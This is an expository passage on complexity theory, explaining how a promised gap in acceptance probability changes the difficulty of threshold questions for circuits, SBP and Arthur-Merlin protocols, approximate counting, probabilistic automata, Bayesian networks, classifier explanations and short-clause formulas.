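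Conversely, an oracle for the gapped threshold question can produce the estimate. For each threshold t = 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9, we build a circuit that runs the original one 220 times and accepts if more than a fraction t of the runs accept. By Hoeffding's bound, the new circuit accepts with probability at least 2/3 if p is at least t + 0.05, and at most 1/3 if p is at most t − 0.05. We ask the oracle about all nine circuits. Because the thresholds are 0.1 apart, at most one circuit can break the promise, and for that circuit the oracle may answer anything. Let T be the largest threshold with a yes answer, or 0 if there is none. Then p lies between T − 0.05 and T + 0.15, so T + 0.05 is within 0.1 of p. For example, if p is 0.52, the oracle must answer yes up to 0.4 and no from 0.6 upward. Either answer at 0.5 gives an acceptable estimate, 0.45 for no or 0.55 for yes.

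The estimation problem is therefore equivalent to the gapped question about circuits, which is complete for the promise version of BPP. An efficient deterministic method for either would prove that BPP equals P.

### BPP in the polynomial hierarchy

The Sipser-Gács-Lautemann theorem, which places BPP in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, also depends on the gap. Lautemann's 1983 proof replaces the coin flips with one "there is" quantifier and one "for all" quantifier. Fortnow gave the proof as a single formula in *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

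We first reduce the program's error below 2⁻ⁿ. Let m be the number of random bits the improved program uses. If the answer for an input is yes, the program accepts on nearly all m-bit strings, and if the answer is no, it accepts on hardly any. To shift a set of strings by a string z, we flip the bits of each member where z has a 1. The formula states that there are m shifts such that every m-bit string y is in at least one of the m shifted copies of the accepting set.

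If the answer is yes, a randomly shifted copy misses any particular string y with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, and all m copies miss it with probability at most 2⁻ⁿᵐ. There are only 2ᵐ strings, so the average number left uncovered is below 1, and some choice of shifts covers every string. If the answer is no, each copy covers at most a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the strings, so m copies cover at most a fraction m/2ⁿ. Because m is a polynomial in n, this fraction is below 1 except for short inputs, which a program can look up in a table.

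Without the gap, checking whether shifted copies cover all strings no longer separates yes answers from no answers. The circuit that accepts 001, 011, 110 and 111 accepts exactly half of its inputs, so the answer to the exact question is no. Shifting these four strings by 011 gives 010, 000, 101 and 100. The original set and the shifted copy together cover all eight strings, as they could for a circuit with a yes answer.

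BPP is closed under complement, so a formula with "for all" first and "there is" second works too. If P equalled NP, the whole polynomial hierarchy, including BPP, would collapse to P. A proof that BPP is larger than P would therefore also prove P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem.

### Whether the coin flips are necessary

The case for P = BPP rests on pseudorandom generators. Such a generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long one that small circuits cannot distinguish from a truly random string. If the seed has only 3 log₂ n bits, there are n³ seeds, so a program can try them all. It runs the BPP program once with each generated string and takes the majority answer. Circuits of the relevant size accept generated strings about as often as truly random ones, so the fraction of runs that accept is close to p, say within 0.1. This error is smaller than the gap of 1/6,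 so the majority is right, and the program has used no coins. For a PP program with a margin of 2⁻⁴⁰, the same error would be far larger than the margin, so the majority could be wrong.

Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved in 1997 that suitable generators exist if some problem solvable in time 2^O(n) requires circuits of exponential size. According to *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026), this assumption is far more believable than P ≠ BPP, so an overwhelming number of computer scientists now accept, reluctantly, that P = BPP.

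The Impagliazzo–Wigderson assumption may be stronger than necessary. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) discusses the promise version of the conjecture, under which an efficient deterministic program could answer the gapped question about circuits. If such a program exists, then some problem whose solutions can be checked in slightly more than polynomial time has no polynomial-size circuits. This conclusion is weaker than the Impagliazzo–Wigderson assumption, and whether the full assumption is necessary is a longstanding open problem. Any proof of the promise version would also prove a lower bound on circuit size, which may explain why the conjecture has resisted proof for so long.

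In July 2026 *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* still listed P versus BPP as unsolved. OpenAI's large release of mathematical results in October did not settle it. Fortnow had Claude compile an index of the release's results in theoretical computer science, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), and P = BPP is not in it. Besides the theorem for logarithmic memory, the index includes a deterministic algorithm for factoring polynomials over prime fields, a task for which the standard fast methods are randomized. Identity testing for general algebraic circuits remains the best-known problem with a fast randomized algorithm but no known fast deterministic one.

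## When the probability is tiny and the gap is a ratio

Some threshold questions have a tiny margin only because the threshold itself is tiny. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits accepts either at most 2⁴⁰ inputs or at least 2⁴¹, and we want to know which. Its acceptance probability is at most 2⁻⁶⁰ in the first case and at least 2⁻⁵⁹ in the second. These bounds differ by only 2⁻⁶⁰, but the second is twice the first.

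Sampling is impractical here because it almost never finds an accepted input. If the acceptance probability is 2⁻⁵⁹, a billion runs have less than a two-in-a-billion chance of including an acceptance, so both cases will almost certainly produce a billion rejections. Telling them apart with 99% confidence takes about 2⁶⁵ runs, or more than a thousand years at a billion runs per second.

Moving the threshold to one half doesn't help either. Padding turns the two probabilities into 1/2 − 2⁻⁶² and 1/2 + 2⁻⁶², whose ratio is almost 1, so the result looks like any other PP question with a tiny margin. The factor of 2 is useful only if we leave the threshold where it is.

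Even with the factor of 2, the question is at least as hard as NP. If we add an unused variable to a formula, the new formula has no solutions when the old one has none, and at least two otherwise. An algorithm that tells "at most one" from "at least two" therefore decides whether the original formula has a solution. But a powerful, untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier that the larger count is the true one.

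### The class SBP

Böhler, Glaßer and Meister (2002), in *Error-bounded probabilistic computations between MA and AM*, named the corresponding class SBP, for "small bounded-error probability". A problem is in SBP if some polynomial-time program that flips coins accepts with probability above (1 + ε)/2^q(n) when the answer is yes and below (1 − ε)/2^q(n) when it is no. Here n is the input length, q is a polynomial and ε is a fixed positive number. Replacing 1/2^q(n) with any other efficiently computable threshold gives the same class. With a threshold of 1.5 × 2⁻⁶⁰ and ε = 1/3, the bounds are 2⁻⁵⁹ and 2⁻⁶⁰, as in the example.

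Böhler and colleagues also derived SBP from PP. We can define PP by comparing the number of a program's accepting strings with the number of its rejecting strings, with a number we can compute, or with the number of another program's accepting strings. If the two numbers must differ by a constant factor, the first comparison gives BPP, the second gives SBP, and the third gives a larger class called BPPpath. These three classes are probably different. If SBP equalled BPP or BPPpath, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

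Running a program k times and accepting only if every run accepts raises the acceptance probability to the k-th power, so a ratio of 2 becomes 2ᵏ. *Complexity Classes of the Week* (2003) notes that the factor in the definition can therefore be exponentially large. This doesn't help sampling, because ten runs also shrink a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ to 2⁻⁶⁰⁰.

The wider ratio does make it easy to combine two SBP questions with OR. We widen both ratios to 4 and scale the counts so that each is above 4 for yes and below 1 for no. Their sum is then above 4 if either answer is yes and below 2 if both are no. Taking the product doesn't work for AND, because a count far above its threshold can make up for one that is below. *Class Description*, an online catalogue entry on SBP, lists a later result that SBP is not closed under AND relative to some oracle. By contrast, Beigel, Reingold and Spielman proved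 that PP is closed under AND.

### Between MA and AM

László Babai introduced MA and AM in 1985 and named them after King Arthur and Merlin. Arthur is a verifier who can flip coins and run polynomial-time programs, and Merlin is an untrusted prover with unlimited computational power. In MA, Merlin sends a proof and Arthur then flips coins to check it. In AM, Arthur sends his coin flips first, and Merlin's proof may depend on them. *Arthur-Merlin Proofs* (Bun, 2023) defines both classes so that if the answer is yes, Merlin can make Arthur accept with probability at least 2/3, and if the answer is no, Arthur accepts with probability at most 1/3 whatever Merlin does.

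SBP contains MA because a random guess can replace Merlin. Suppose Merlin's proof has 20 bits. Arthur repeats his check with fresh coins enough times to bring its error probability below 2⁻²². A program picks a random 20-bit string and checks it as Arthur would. If the answer is yes, at least one of the 2²⁰ strings is a good proof, so the program accepts with probability above (3/4) × 2⁻²⁰. If the answer is no, each string passes with probability below 2⁻²², so the program accepts with probability below (1/4) × 2⁻²⁰. The first probability is at least three times the second.

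SBP in turn lies inside AM, by a hashing argument. Volkovich, in *The Untold Story of SBP*, calls it the only known natural class between MA and AM. Whether MA and AM differ is a long-standing open question. Böhler and colleagues found oracles relative to which SBP differs from MA and from AM, so any proof that SBP equals either class would have to use methods that do not relativize.

Like BPP, SBP may have no complete problems. In *Small Bounded-Error Computations and Completeness*, Böhler, Glaßer and Meister (2003) constructed an oracle relative to which neither SBP nor AM has a complete problem.

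### Proving that a set is large

Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser devised a protocol in which a prover shows that a set is large. UIC's *Lecture 20* (2025) presents it with a random hash function and a random target. Let S be the set of inputs that the 100-bit circuit accepts. The prover claims that S has at least 2⁴¹ members, and the verifier should reject the claim if S has at most 2⁴⁰.

1. The verifier picks 42 random subsets of the 100 input positions and 42 random target bits, and sends them all to the prover.
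2. The prover replies with a 100-bit string x.
3. The verifier accepts if the circuit accepts x and if, for each subset, the parity of x's bits in that subset equals the target bit.

The hash function is the rule that turns x into its 42 parities. As a smaller example, the three-bit circuit from the beginning accepts 001, 011, 110 and 111. Suppose the verifier picks three subsets: the first two bits, the last bit, and the first and last bits. The four accepted strings then hash to 011, 111, 001 and 010. If the target is 001, the prover sends 110. The prover fails if the target is 000, because no accepted string hashes to it.

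In the 100-bit case, any particular string matches the target with probability 2⁻⁴², because the target bits are random. If S has at most 2⁴⁰ members, the probability that any of them matches is at most 2⁴⁰ × 2⁻⁴² = 1/4. When none matches, even an all-powerful prover has no matching member to send, so the verifier can reveal all its coin flips.

Now suppose S has 2⁴¹ members. Their individual chances of matching add up to 1/2, but this sum counts cases with several matches more than once, so we subtract the probability that both members of a pair match, summed over all pairs. Two different strings have the same parity on a random subset with probability 1/2, and the target bit then equals that parity with probability 1/2. Over all 42 subsets, both strings match with probability 2⁻⁸⁴. There are fewer than 2⁸¹ pairs, so we subtract at most 1/8. The prover can therefore answer with probability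 at least 3/8, and a larger set improves its chances.

The hash length has to suit the claimed size. With 30 parities, both the large and the small set would almost always contain a match, and with 60, neither would be likely to contain one.

The verifier must now distinguish a success rate of at least 3/8 from one of at most 1/4, an additive gap that sampling can handle. It sends many pairs of hash functions and targets at once and accepts if the prover answers at least 5/16 of them. By Hoeffding's bound, 590 pairs are enough to reduce the error to 1%. Seeing the pairs together doesn't help a dishonest prover, because its success on each depends only on whether a match exists.

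Taking products of the set achieves the same result with one longer hash. The prover has to find a list of 14 members of S, a string of 1,400 bits, instead of a single member. There are at most 2⁵⁶⁰ such lists if S is small and at least 2⁵⁷⁴ if it is large. With 567 parities, the expected number of matching lists is at most 1/128 if S is small and at least 128 if it is large. For this type of hash function, the variance of the number of matches is at most its mean, so by Chebyshev's inequality a large S has no match with probability at most 1/128. A single question therefore gives the right answer more than 99% of the time.

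Böhler and colleagues proved that AM contains SBP using an older method of Sipser's, in which an honest prover never fails. The verifier sends k hash functions with k output bits each. The prover has to name a member x of the set and, for each hash function, another member that hashes to the same value as x. If this is impossible, each member has a hash value that no other member shares under at least one of the k functions. Each function has only 2ᵏ values, so the set has at most k × 2ᵏ members. The prover can therefore always answer if the set has more than k × 2ᵏ members, but can answer with probability at most 1/2 if it has at most 2ᵏ⁻¹. A ratio of 2 is too small for this method, so the proof first widens it by taking products.

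A factor of exactly 2 also arises when a prover wants to show that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Bun considers the set of all networks made by relabelling either one. If the two networks have n points and no symmetries, this set has n! members when the two are the same and 2 × n! when they are different. For 100 points, a random network belongs to the smaller set with probability about 2⁻⁴⁴²⁵. The prover sends a network that matches the target, together with the relabelling that shows it belongs to the set. For networks with symmetries, counting pairs of a network and one of its symmetries restores the factor of 2.

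The protocol can only prove that a set is large, since a prover could make a large set look small by withholding members. A similar protocol for upper bounds probably doesn't exist. Adding an unused variable to a formula doubles its number of solutions, so the formula then has either none or at least two. A protocol for upper bounds could prove that it has none, and AM would then contain the complement of every NP problem. Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos showed that this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its second level.

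### Approximate counting with an NP oracle

If we replace the prover with an NP oracle, we can estimate a count from above as well as from below, because the oracle's "no" answers are reliable. Larry Stockmeyer showed in the 1980s that a randomized polynomial-time program with such an oracle can approximate any #P function. *Counting Problems* (Trevisan, 2010) builds the algorithm from a rough test that should answer yes if a formula has at least 2ᵏ⁺¹ solutions and no if it has fewer than 2ᵏ. Either answer is acceptable between these values.

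For k of 6 or more, the test picks a random hash function with k − 5 output bits and asks the oracle whether at least 48 solutions hash to all zeros. This is an NP question, because 48 such solutions are a short proof. If the formula has at least 2ᵏ⁺¹ solutions, the expected number that hash to all zeros is at least 64. If it has fewer than 2ᵏ, the expected number is below 32. In both cases the actual number is on the correct side of 48 with probability at least 3/4, and a majority vote over repeated tests makes errors rare. For smaller k, the test can ask the oracle directly whether there are at least 2ᵏ solutions.

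The program runs the test for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the first no comes at some k ≥ 1, that no means there are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ solutions, and the yes at k − 1 means there are at least 2ᵏ⁻¹, so the estimate 2ᵏ is within a factor of 2. If the answer is already no at k = 0, the formula has at most one solution, and one more question determines whether it has one or none.

We can then sharpen the estimate by joining 70 copies of the formula with AND, giving each copy its own variables. If the original has t solutions, the combined formula has t⁷⁰. If we estimate t⁷⁰ within a factor of 2, the 70th root of that estimate is within 1% of t.

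Fortnow adds in *Beyond NP* (2005) that the program needs no coins if its oracle can answer questions from the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. *Stockmeyer's Approximate Counting Method* (2009) points out that an efficient method for estimating every count within a factor of 2 without the NP oracle would be a breakthrough, because it could tell formulas with no solutions from formulas with many. In practice, satisfiability solvers can often replace the oracle. By 2019, approximate counters built this way could handle some formulas with half a million variables in under two hours.

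Some counting problems can be approximated efficiently without an oracle. Stockmeyer asked whether approximating the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones is NP-hard. Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda later found an efficient randomized algorithm for this approximation, although computing the permanent exactly is #P-complete.

Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani connected approximate counting to drawing random solutions. To estimate a count from random solutions, we look at how often the first variable is true, fix it at its more common value, and continue with the next variable. In the three-bit circuit, half of the accepted strings start with 1. All of those have 1 as their second bit, and half of them end in 1. Only 111 is left, so the count is 1 divided by ½ × 1 × ½, which is 4. Conversely, we can use estimated counts to decide how often to set each variable to true, and so build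 a random solution one variable at a time.

With an NP oracle, this gives solutions that are almost uniformly distributed. Perfect uniformity originally required an oracle for the second level of the hierarchy. *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle* (Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank, 1998) achieved it with an NP oracle by applying hashing directly.

### Why hashing cannot settle an exact count

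Trevisan explains that approximate counting lies within the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. Toda's theorem shows that exact counting is enough to solve every problem in the hierarchy, so the two tasks cannot be equally hard unless the hierarchy collapses.

In the hashing protocol, the extra difficulty comes from ratios close to 1. Suppose a prover claims that a circuit with 100 input bits accepts 2⁴⁰ + 1 inputs when it accepts only 2⁴⁰. Widening the ratio to 2 takes lists of about 760 billion inputs, so a single reply would be 76 trillion bits long. The exact threshold question for the same circuit requires distinguishing 2⁹⁹ + 1 accepted inputs from 2⁹⁹, which takes lists of about 4 × 10²⁹ inputs.

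Estimates also become less reliable when we subtract them. If two counts are each known to within 1%, and they differ by less than that, we may not know which is larger. A comment on *Stockmeyer's Approximate Counting Method* explains that this is why an obvious way to simulate quantum computers fails. The answer to a quantum computation depends on the difference between two #P functions, and this difference can be far smaller than the error in an estimate of either.

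But the hashing proof still works when the circuit queries an oracle, which is an advantage over the known proofs of exact counts, which turn the circuit into polynomials over a finite field. The hashing verifier only takes parities of the strings and runs the circuit on the prover's reply, so it can send the circuit's queries to the oracle, and none of the probabilities change. The protocol therefore relativizes, as does the proof by Böhler and colleagues that AM contains SBP.

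An honest prover needs only an NP oracle, not unlimited power or the ability to count, because its task is to find an accepted string that matches the target. It first asks the oracle whether any match exists. It then asks whether there is a match that starts with 0, fixes the first bit accordingly, and goes on to the next bit. This takes 101 questions for a 100-bit string. Bellare and colleagues use the same bit-by-bit search to list the solutions that share a hash value. A prover that could only generate members of S, without being able to search for one with the right parities, might have to go through all 2⁴¹ of them (about two trillion) to answer a single question from the verifier.

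## How the margin changes the difficulty in particular models

The results so far concern circuits that can compute anything. In practice, people ask threshold questions about more specialized models, and some of these questions also involve a search or an observation. How much a gap helps varies widely across these cases.

### Probabilistic automata

Michael Rabin encountered the gap condition in probabilistic finite automata nine years before Gill's thesis. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, and its only memory is its current state, one of finitely many. In a probabilistic automaton, the current state and the next symbol determine only the probability of moving to each state. Let p(x) be the probability of ending in an accepting state after reading x. In *Probabilistic Automata* (1963), Rabin called a threshold λ a cut-point and studied the set of strings with p(x)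 > λ.

Multiplying one matrix per symbol gives p(x) exactly, so time is not the obstacle here. Rabin asked whether a deterministic automaton, which also has a fixed number of states, can recognize the same set, and showed that in general it can't. His example has two states and starts in the non-accepting one. On reading a 1 in the non-accepting state, or a 0 in the accepting state, it switches with probability 1/2; otherwise it stays where it is. After 011, it is in the accepting state with probability 3/4, which is 0.110 in binary. For every string, the binary digits of p(x) after the point are the string in reverse. Any two cut-points have such a value between them, so they give different sets. There are uncountably many cut-points but only countably many deterministic automata, so for some cut-points no deterministic automaton recognizes the set.

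Rabin then considered running the automaton N times on the same string and comparing the fraction of runs that accept with λ. The N required depends on how far p(x) is from λ, but anyone who knows that distance already has the answer, which makes the experiment "superfluous". He therefore called a cut-point λ isolated if there is a δ > 0 such that |p(x) − λ| ≥ δ for every string x. A single N then works for all strings. The same gap condition, applied to polynomial-time programs, was later used to define BPP.

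With an isolated cut-point, some deterministic automaton always accepts the same strings as the probabilistic one. If the probabilistic automaton has n states, one of them accepting, the deterministic one needs at most (1 + 1/δ)ⁿ⁻¹ states. Two strings need different states in the deterministic automaton only if some continuation leads to acceptance after one and rejection after the other. The two final acceptance probabilities then lie on opposite sides of λ, each at least δ away, so they differ by at least 2δ. This means that the lists of n state probabilities after reading the original two strings must also differ by at least 2δ in total. Since the entries in each list are non-negative and add up to 1, only a limited number of lists can be this far apart, so the deterministic automaton needs only finitely many states.

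For ten states and a gap of 1/6, the bound is 7⁹, or about 40 million states. For a gap of 0.01, it is about 10¹⁸. Rabin showed that the true number can be much smaller. He gave a two-state automaton and a series of cut-points. For the nth cut-point, the gap is 3⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ and the smallest deterministic automaton has exactly n + 1 states. When n = 20, that automaton has 21 states, while the bound is about 10 billion. *Tight bounds on the simulation of unary probabilistic automata by deterministic automata*, by Milani and Pighizzini, improves the bound for one-symbol alphabets.

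As with BPP, someone has to prove that the gap exists. Alberto Bertoni and colleagues showed in 1977 that no algorithm can decide whether a given cut-point is isolated. Kilian also proved this in *Two Undecidability Results in Probabilistic Automata Theory* (1985).

Rabin was partly interested in circuits with unreliable components, whose transition probabilities nobody knows exactly. If every transition has a positive probability and the cut-point is isolated, small enough changes to the probabilities leave the recognized set unchanged. But these automata are weak, because whether they accept a long string can depend only on a fixed number of its final symbols. When some transitions have probability zero, an isolated cut-point does not guarantee stability. Changing a zero to a tiny positive number can change the set, and Harry Kesten found an example where small changes to the other probabilities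 also change it.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network describes how uncertain variables depend on one another, for example how diseases cause symptoms. Arrows connect the variables without forming a loop, and a variable's parents are those with arrows pointing to it. Each variable has a table with the probabilities of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

Every circuit can be written as such a network. The input bits become variables without parents that are true with probability 1/2, and each gate becomes a variable whose table contains only zeros and ones. The three-bit circuit becomes a network with six variables, a, b, c, g, h and o, in which o is true with probability 4/8. The question "is this event's probability above t?" is therefore at least as hard as the exact threshold question for circuits. Kwisthout and de Campos, in *Computational Complexity of Bayesian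 Networks*, list it as PP-complete, even with two-valued variables and no observations. It becomes easy if the network is a tree or has bounded treewidth (treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree), because the probability can then be calculated exactly, so the margin doesn't matter.

If no variable has been observed, sampling solves the gapped version. A program draws values for the variables without parents, then for their children, and so on along the arrows. Each pass gives one sample, and Hoeffding's bound gives the number of samples needed. This works only if the margin is additive. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out that the number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy is finite only if the probability is not zero, and that deciding whether it is zero is NP-hard.

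Most uses of Bayesian networks do involve observations. A doctor wants the probability of a disease given the symptoms, which is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the symptoms. The simplest method is to sample as before and discard every sample that contradicts the observations. For a margin of 1/6, 83 usable samples are enough, but collecting them takes about 87 million passes if the observations have a probability of 2⁻²⁰.

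Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating a conditional probability with any absolute error below 1/2 is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can do it in general unless P equals NP. Always answering 1/2 guarantees an error of at most 1/2. According to the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference*, estimating the probability within a constant factor is also NP-hard.

A small network shows how observations cause the difficulty. Take a formula F with 20 variables, each true with probability 1/2, and add a variable w that is true with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. Let e be true if F or w is true. Suppose we observe that e is true and ask for the probability that F is true.

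- If F has no solution, only w can have made e true, so the probability is 0.
- If F has at least one solution, it is true with probability at least 2⁻²⁰, about a million times the probability of w. The conditional probability is then above 0.999999.

The probabilities in the two cases are almost as far apart as possible, yet telling them apart decides whether F has a solution. A single observed variable is enough to create this difficulty, as Dagum and Luby (1997) also state in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*. Their result allows conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. If instead every entry in the observed variable's table is at least 0.1, the observation occurs in at least one sample in ten, and it is practical to discard the rest. With 20 such observed variables, the guarantee falls to one sample in 10²⁰.

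Observations don't make the exact question harder. Asking whether o has probability above 1/2 given e is the same as asking whether samples with e and o outnumber samples with e but not o, which is a PP question. If there is a gap of 1/6 on each side of 1/2, one count must be at least twice the other, and this is the comparison that defines BPPpath.

Any comparison of this kind can also be written as a network that flips a coin to pick one of two programs and runs it. We observe that the program accepted and ask which one it was. The gapped question with observations is therefore complete for the promise version of BPPpath, while without observations it is complete for the promise version of BPP. Even with observations, the gapped question is probably easier than the exact one, because it lies within the polynomial hierarchy. With an NP oracle, Stockmeyer's method estimates both counts to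 within 1%, which is enough to tell which is twice the other.

### Explaining a classifier's decision

Suppose a classifier has rejected a loan application, and the applicant wants to know which facts in it were decisive. One possible answer is a small set of inputs such that changing all the others at random would rarely alter the decision. Stephan Wäldchen and co-authors made this precise for classifiers written as circuits, and *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) credits them with the definition. A set S of input bits is δ-relevant for an input x if keeping the bits in S fixed and randomizing the rest leaves the classifier's output unchanged with probability at least δ.

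The three-bit circuit that outputs b when a is 1 and c when a is 0 accepts the input 110. If we fix only b = 1, the circuit accepts with probability 3/4. If we fix a = 1 as well, it always accepts. But if we fix b = 1 and c = 0, the probability falls to 1/2. A larger set of fixed bits can thus be a worse explanation, so a search can't simply start with all bits fixed and free them until the probability drops.

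The decision problem asks whether a δ-relevant set with at most k bits exists. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) states that this problem is NP^PP-complete for every δ with 1/2 ≤ δ < 1. NP^PP contains the problems that an NP program can solve with a PP oracle. For this problem, the program guesses a set S of at most k bits and asks the oracle whether S is δ-relevant. By Toda's theorem, NP^PP contains the polynomial hierarchy.

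In the hardness proof, the set S must be able to encode a guess. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019) uses pairs of input bits, with a condition on each pair that random bits meet with probability 3/4. Fixing either bit guarantees the condition. If S left three pairs untouched, all three conditions would hold with probability 27/64, which is below 1/2 and therefore below δ. So S must fix a bit in all but at most two of the pairs, and which of the two bits it fixes can carry information.

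Now suppose that either some set of at most k bits reaches δ or no such set exceeds δ − γ, where γ is the gap. The program can still guess S, but it tests S by sampling instead of calling the PP oracle. With δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.15, about 410 runs can check one set with a 1% chance of error. This places the gapped problem in NP^BPP, where the BPP oracle may give either answer for sets whose probability lies inside the gap. The same procedure is a Merlin–Arthur protocol in which Merlin sends S and Arthur tests it by sampling. If efficient randomized programs can always be replaced by efficient deterministic ones, the problem is in NP.

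A set can be hard to find even when the gap makes it easy to check. Consider a network of points and links with one input bit per point, and a classifier that accepts if every link has at least one endpoint whose bit is 1. Let x be the input with all bits equal to 1. If S contains an endpoint of every link, the classifier accepts with probability 1. If S misses a link, the bits at both its endpoints are random and are both 0 with probability 1/4, so the classifier accepts with probability at most 3/4. Despite this large gap, deciding whether k points can touch every link is the NP-complete problem vertex cover.

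*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) warns that estimating probabilities without assuming a gap may lose the formal guarantee. If a set's true probability is 0.899, sampling cannot reliably determine whether the probability reaches 0.9. The paper instead considers decision trees, which test one input at a time. For a fixed set, adding up the probabilities of a tree's branches gives the exact value, so no gap is necessary. With a relaxed definition of relevance, the paper finds, in polynomial time, sets from which nothing can be removed, though such a set may not be the smallest possible.

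### Formulas with short clauses

In the models above, somebody has to promise a gap. When a formula is an AND of clauses with at most a fixed number k of terms each, part of the gap exists automatically. *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time*, by Shyan Akmal and Ryan Williams, proves that for every fixed k a deterministic program can decide in linear time whether at least half of all assignments satisfy such a formula. This problem, called MajSat, is PP-complete when clauses can have any length, and for years researchers assumed that short clauses made no difference. Akmal and Williams found many papers that claimed or conjectured that it stays hard with three terms per clause.

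The algorithm is simple for k = 2. A two-term clause is true with probability 3/4. If the formula contains three clauses that share no variables, all three are true with probability 27/64, so the answer is no. Otherwise, we pick clauses that share no variables until no more can be added. This gives at most two clauses and four variables, and every other clause contains at least one of these variables. We try every setting of these variables, at most 16 in total. Each setting leaves clauses with at most one term, whose solutions are easy to count.

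With three terms per clause, the same step leaves two-term clauses, and counting their solutions exactly is #P-complete, so the algorithm has to answer some questions without computing the count. For example, if the variable z occurs in every clause, setting z to true satisfies the formula, so at least half of all assignments satisfy it. The running time is still linear, but the constant factor in the published analysis for three terms exceeds 10¹¹⁸. Akmal and Williams say they did not try to keep it small.

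*On the Satisfaction Probability of k-CNF Formulas* (Tantau, 2022) gives a simpler explanation for why "at least half" is easy. The satisfaction probabilities of unrestricted formulas can lie as close to one half as we like. But when each clause has at most k literals, the possible values never form an infinite increasing sequence, so every threshold has an interval directly below it that contains no possible value.

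For k = 2, the possible satisfaction probabilities of a formula with two-term clauses start at 1, 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and 17/32 and continue down toward 1/2. The value 1/2 is also possible, and the next one below it is 15/32. A threshold halfway between these two, at 31/64, therefore guarantees a margin of 1/64. About 9,400 random assignments are then enough to decide "at least half" with a 1% chance of error, without any promise about the formula.

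Tantau proved the theorem by induction on k. With one term per clause, the only possible values are 0 and 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which contain no infinite increasing sequence. For larger k, suppose such a sequence existed. All formulas after the first would have a probability above some fixed positive number, which limits how many clauses without shared variables they can contain. Fixing the variables in those clauses, as in the algorithm for k = 2, splits each formula's probability into a bounded number of parts, each a possible value for k − 1. By the induction hypothesis, the values for k − 1 contain no infinite increasing sequence, so sums of a bounded number of them don't either.

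The gap also gives a deterministic algorithm. Suppose a formula contains the clauses (a ∨ x₁), (a ∨ x₂), …, (a ∨ x₂₀). We can replace them with the single clause (a). This loses only assignments in which a is false and all twenty x variables are true, so the probability falls by at most 2⁻²¹. That is much less than the gap of 1/32, so a probability of at least 1/2 stays at least 1/2. Repeating such replacements eventually produces a formula whose size depends only on k and the threshold, and trying all its assignments gives the answer. The size of the gap for k = 3 at one half was an open question in Tantau's paper, and the known general bounds on gap sizes are extremely small.

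### Why "more than half" is harder

There is no corresponding gap above one half. The formula (a ∨ x₁) ∧ … ∧ (a ∨ xₘ) is true with probability 1/2 + 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾, which approaches 1/2 as m grows. To decide whether a probability is strictly more than half, an algorithm has to distinguish these values from exactly 1/2.

Deciding whether strictly more than half of the assignments satisfy a formula with k-term clauses is NP-complete for every k ≥ 4. The translation that placed NP inside PP shows this by adding a new variable z to every clause of a formula with three-term clauses. For k = 3, removing z leaves two-term clauses, whose satisfiability is easy to decide, and Akmal and Williams showed that the question is in P.

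For larger k, the question is in NP rather than PP-complete, because the replacement algorithm can still use the gap below one half. The algorithm produces a smaller formula whose solutions all satisfy the original. If the smaller formula's probability is above or below 1/2, the original's is on the same side. If it is exactly 1/2, the original's probability is above 1/2 precisely when the original has a solution that the replacements removed. One such solution is a short proof that the probability exceeds 1/2.

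The difficulty varies in a surprisingly irregular way at other thresholds. Tantau showed that, for four terms per clause, "more than 15/32" is NP-complete, while "more than 63/128" is complete for NL. NL is a class inside P that contains satisfiability for two-term clauses. "More than 15/16" is trivial, because a single clause excludes at least 1/16 of all assignments.

The automatic gap depends on a fixed threshold and a fixed clause length. Deciding whether a formula with three-term clauses has more than 2 to the power n/3 solutions is PP-complete, since the threshold, as a fraction of all 2ⁿ assignments, shrinks as n grows. A single long clause can also remove the gap. Akmal and Williams take a formula F with three-term clauses and n variables, add a new variable z to each clause, and then add one long clause, (¬z ∨ y₁ ∨ … ∨ yₜ). When z is true, the long clause excludes a fraction 2⁻ᵗ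 of the assignments. The probability that a random assignment satisfies the new formula is therefore at least 1/2 exactly when F has at least 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ solutions. Deciding whether the probability is at least 1/2 is thus PP-complete for formulas with four-term clauses and one long clause.

Conditioning has a similar effect, as it does in Bayesian networks. Suppose we could decide whether a variable is true in at least half of the solutions of a formula with three-term clauses. We could then find a solution, if one exists, by fixing each variable in turn at its more common value, so the question is NP-hard. A gap does not help here because the solutions may be a tiny fraction of all assignments.

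If a gap is promised on both sides of one half, deciding whether the probability is more than half is easy for every k. Random sampling is enough, and Tantau notes that a method by Luca Trevisan does it deterministically in linear time.

The table lists each exact question beside its gapped version. For Bayesian networks and classifiers, the complexity classes in the last column are the promise versions.

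| Model and question | Exact | With a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic automaton with n states, one accepting: p(x) > λ | A deterministic automaton may not exist | At most (1 + 1/δ)ⁿ⁻¹ deterministic states |
| Bayesian network, nothing observed | PP-complete | BPP |
| Bayesian network with observations | PP-complete | BPPpath, NP-hard |
| Classifier: is there a δ-relevant set of k bits? | NP^PP-complete for 1/2 ≤ δ < 1 | NP^BPP, NP-hard |
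| At most k terms per clause: at least half | Linear time | Linear time; the gap below 1/2 is automatic |
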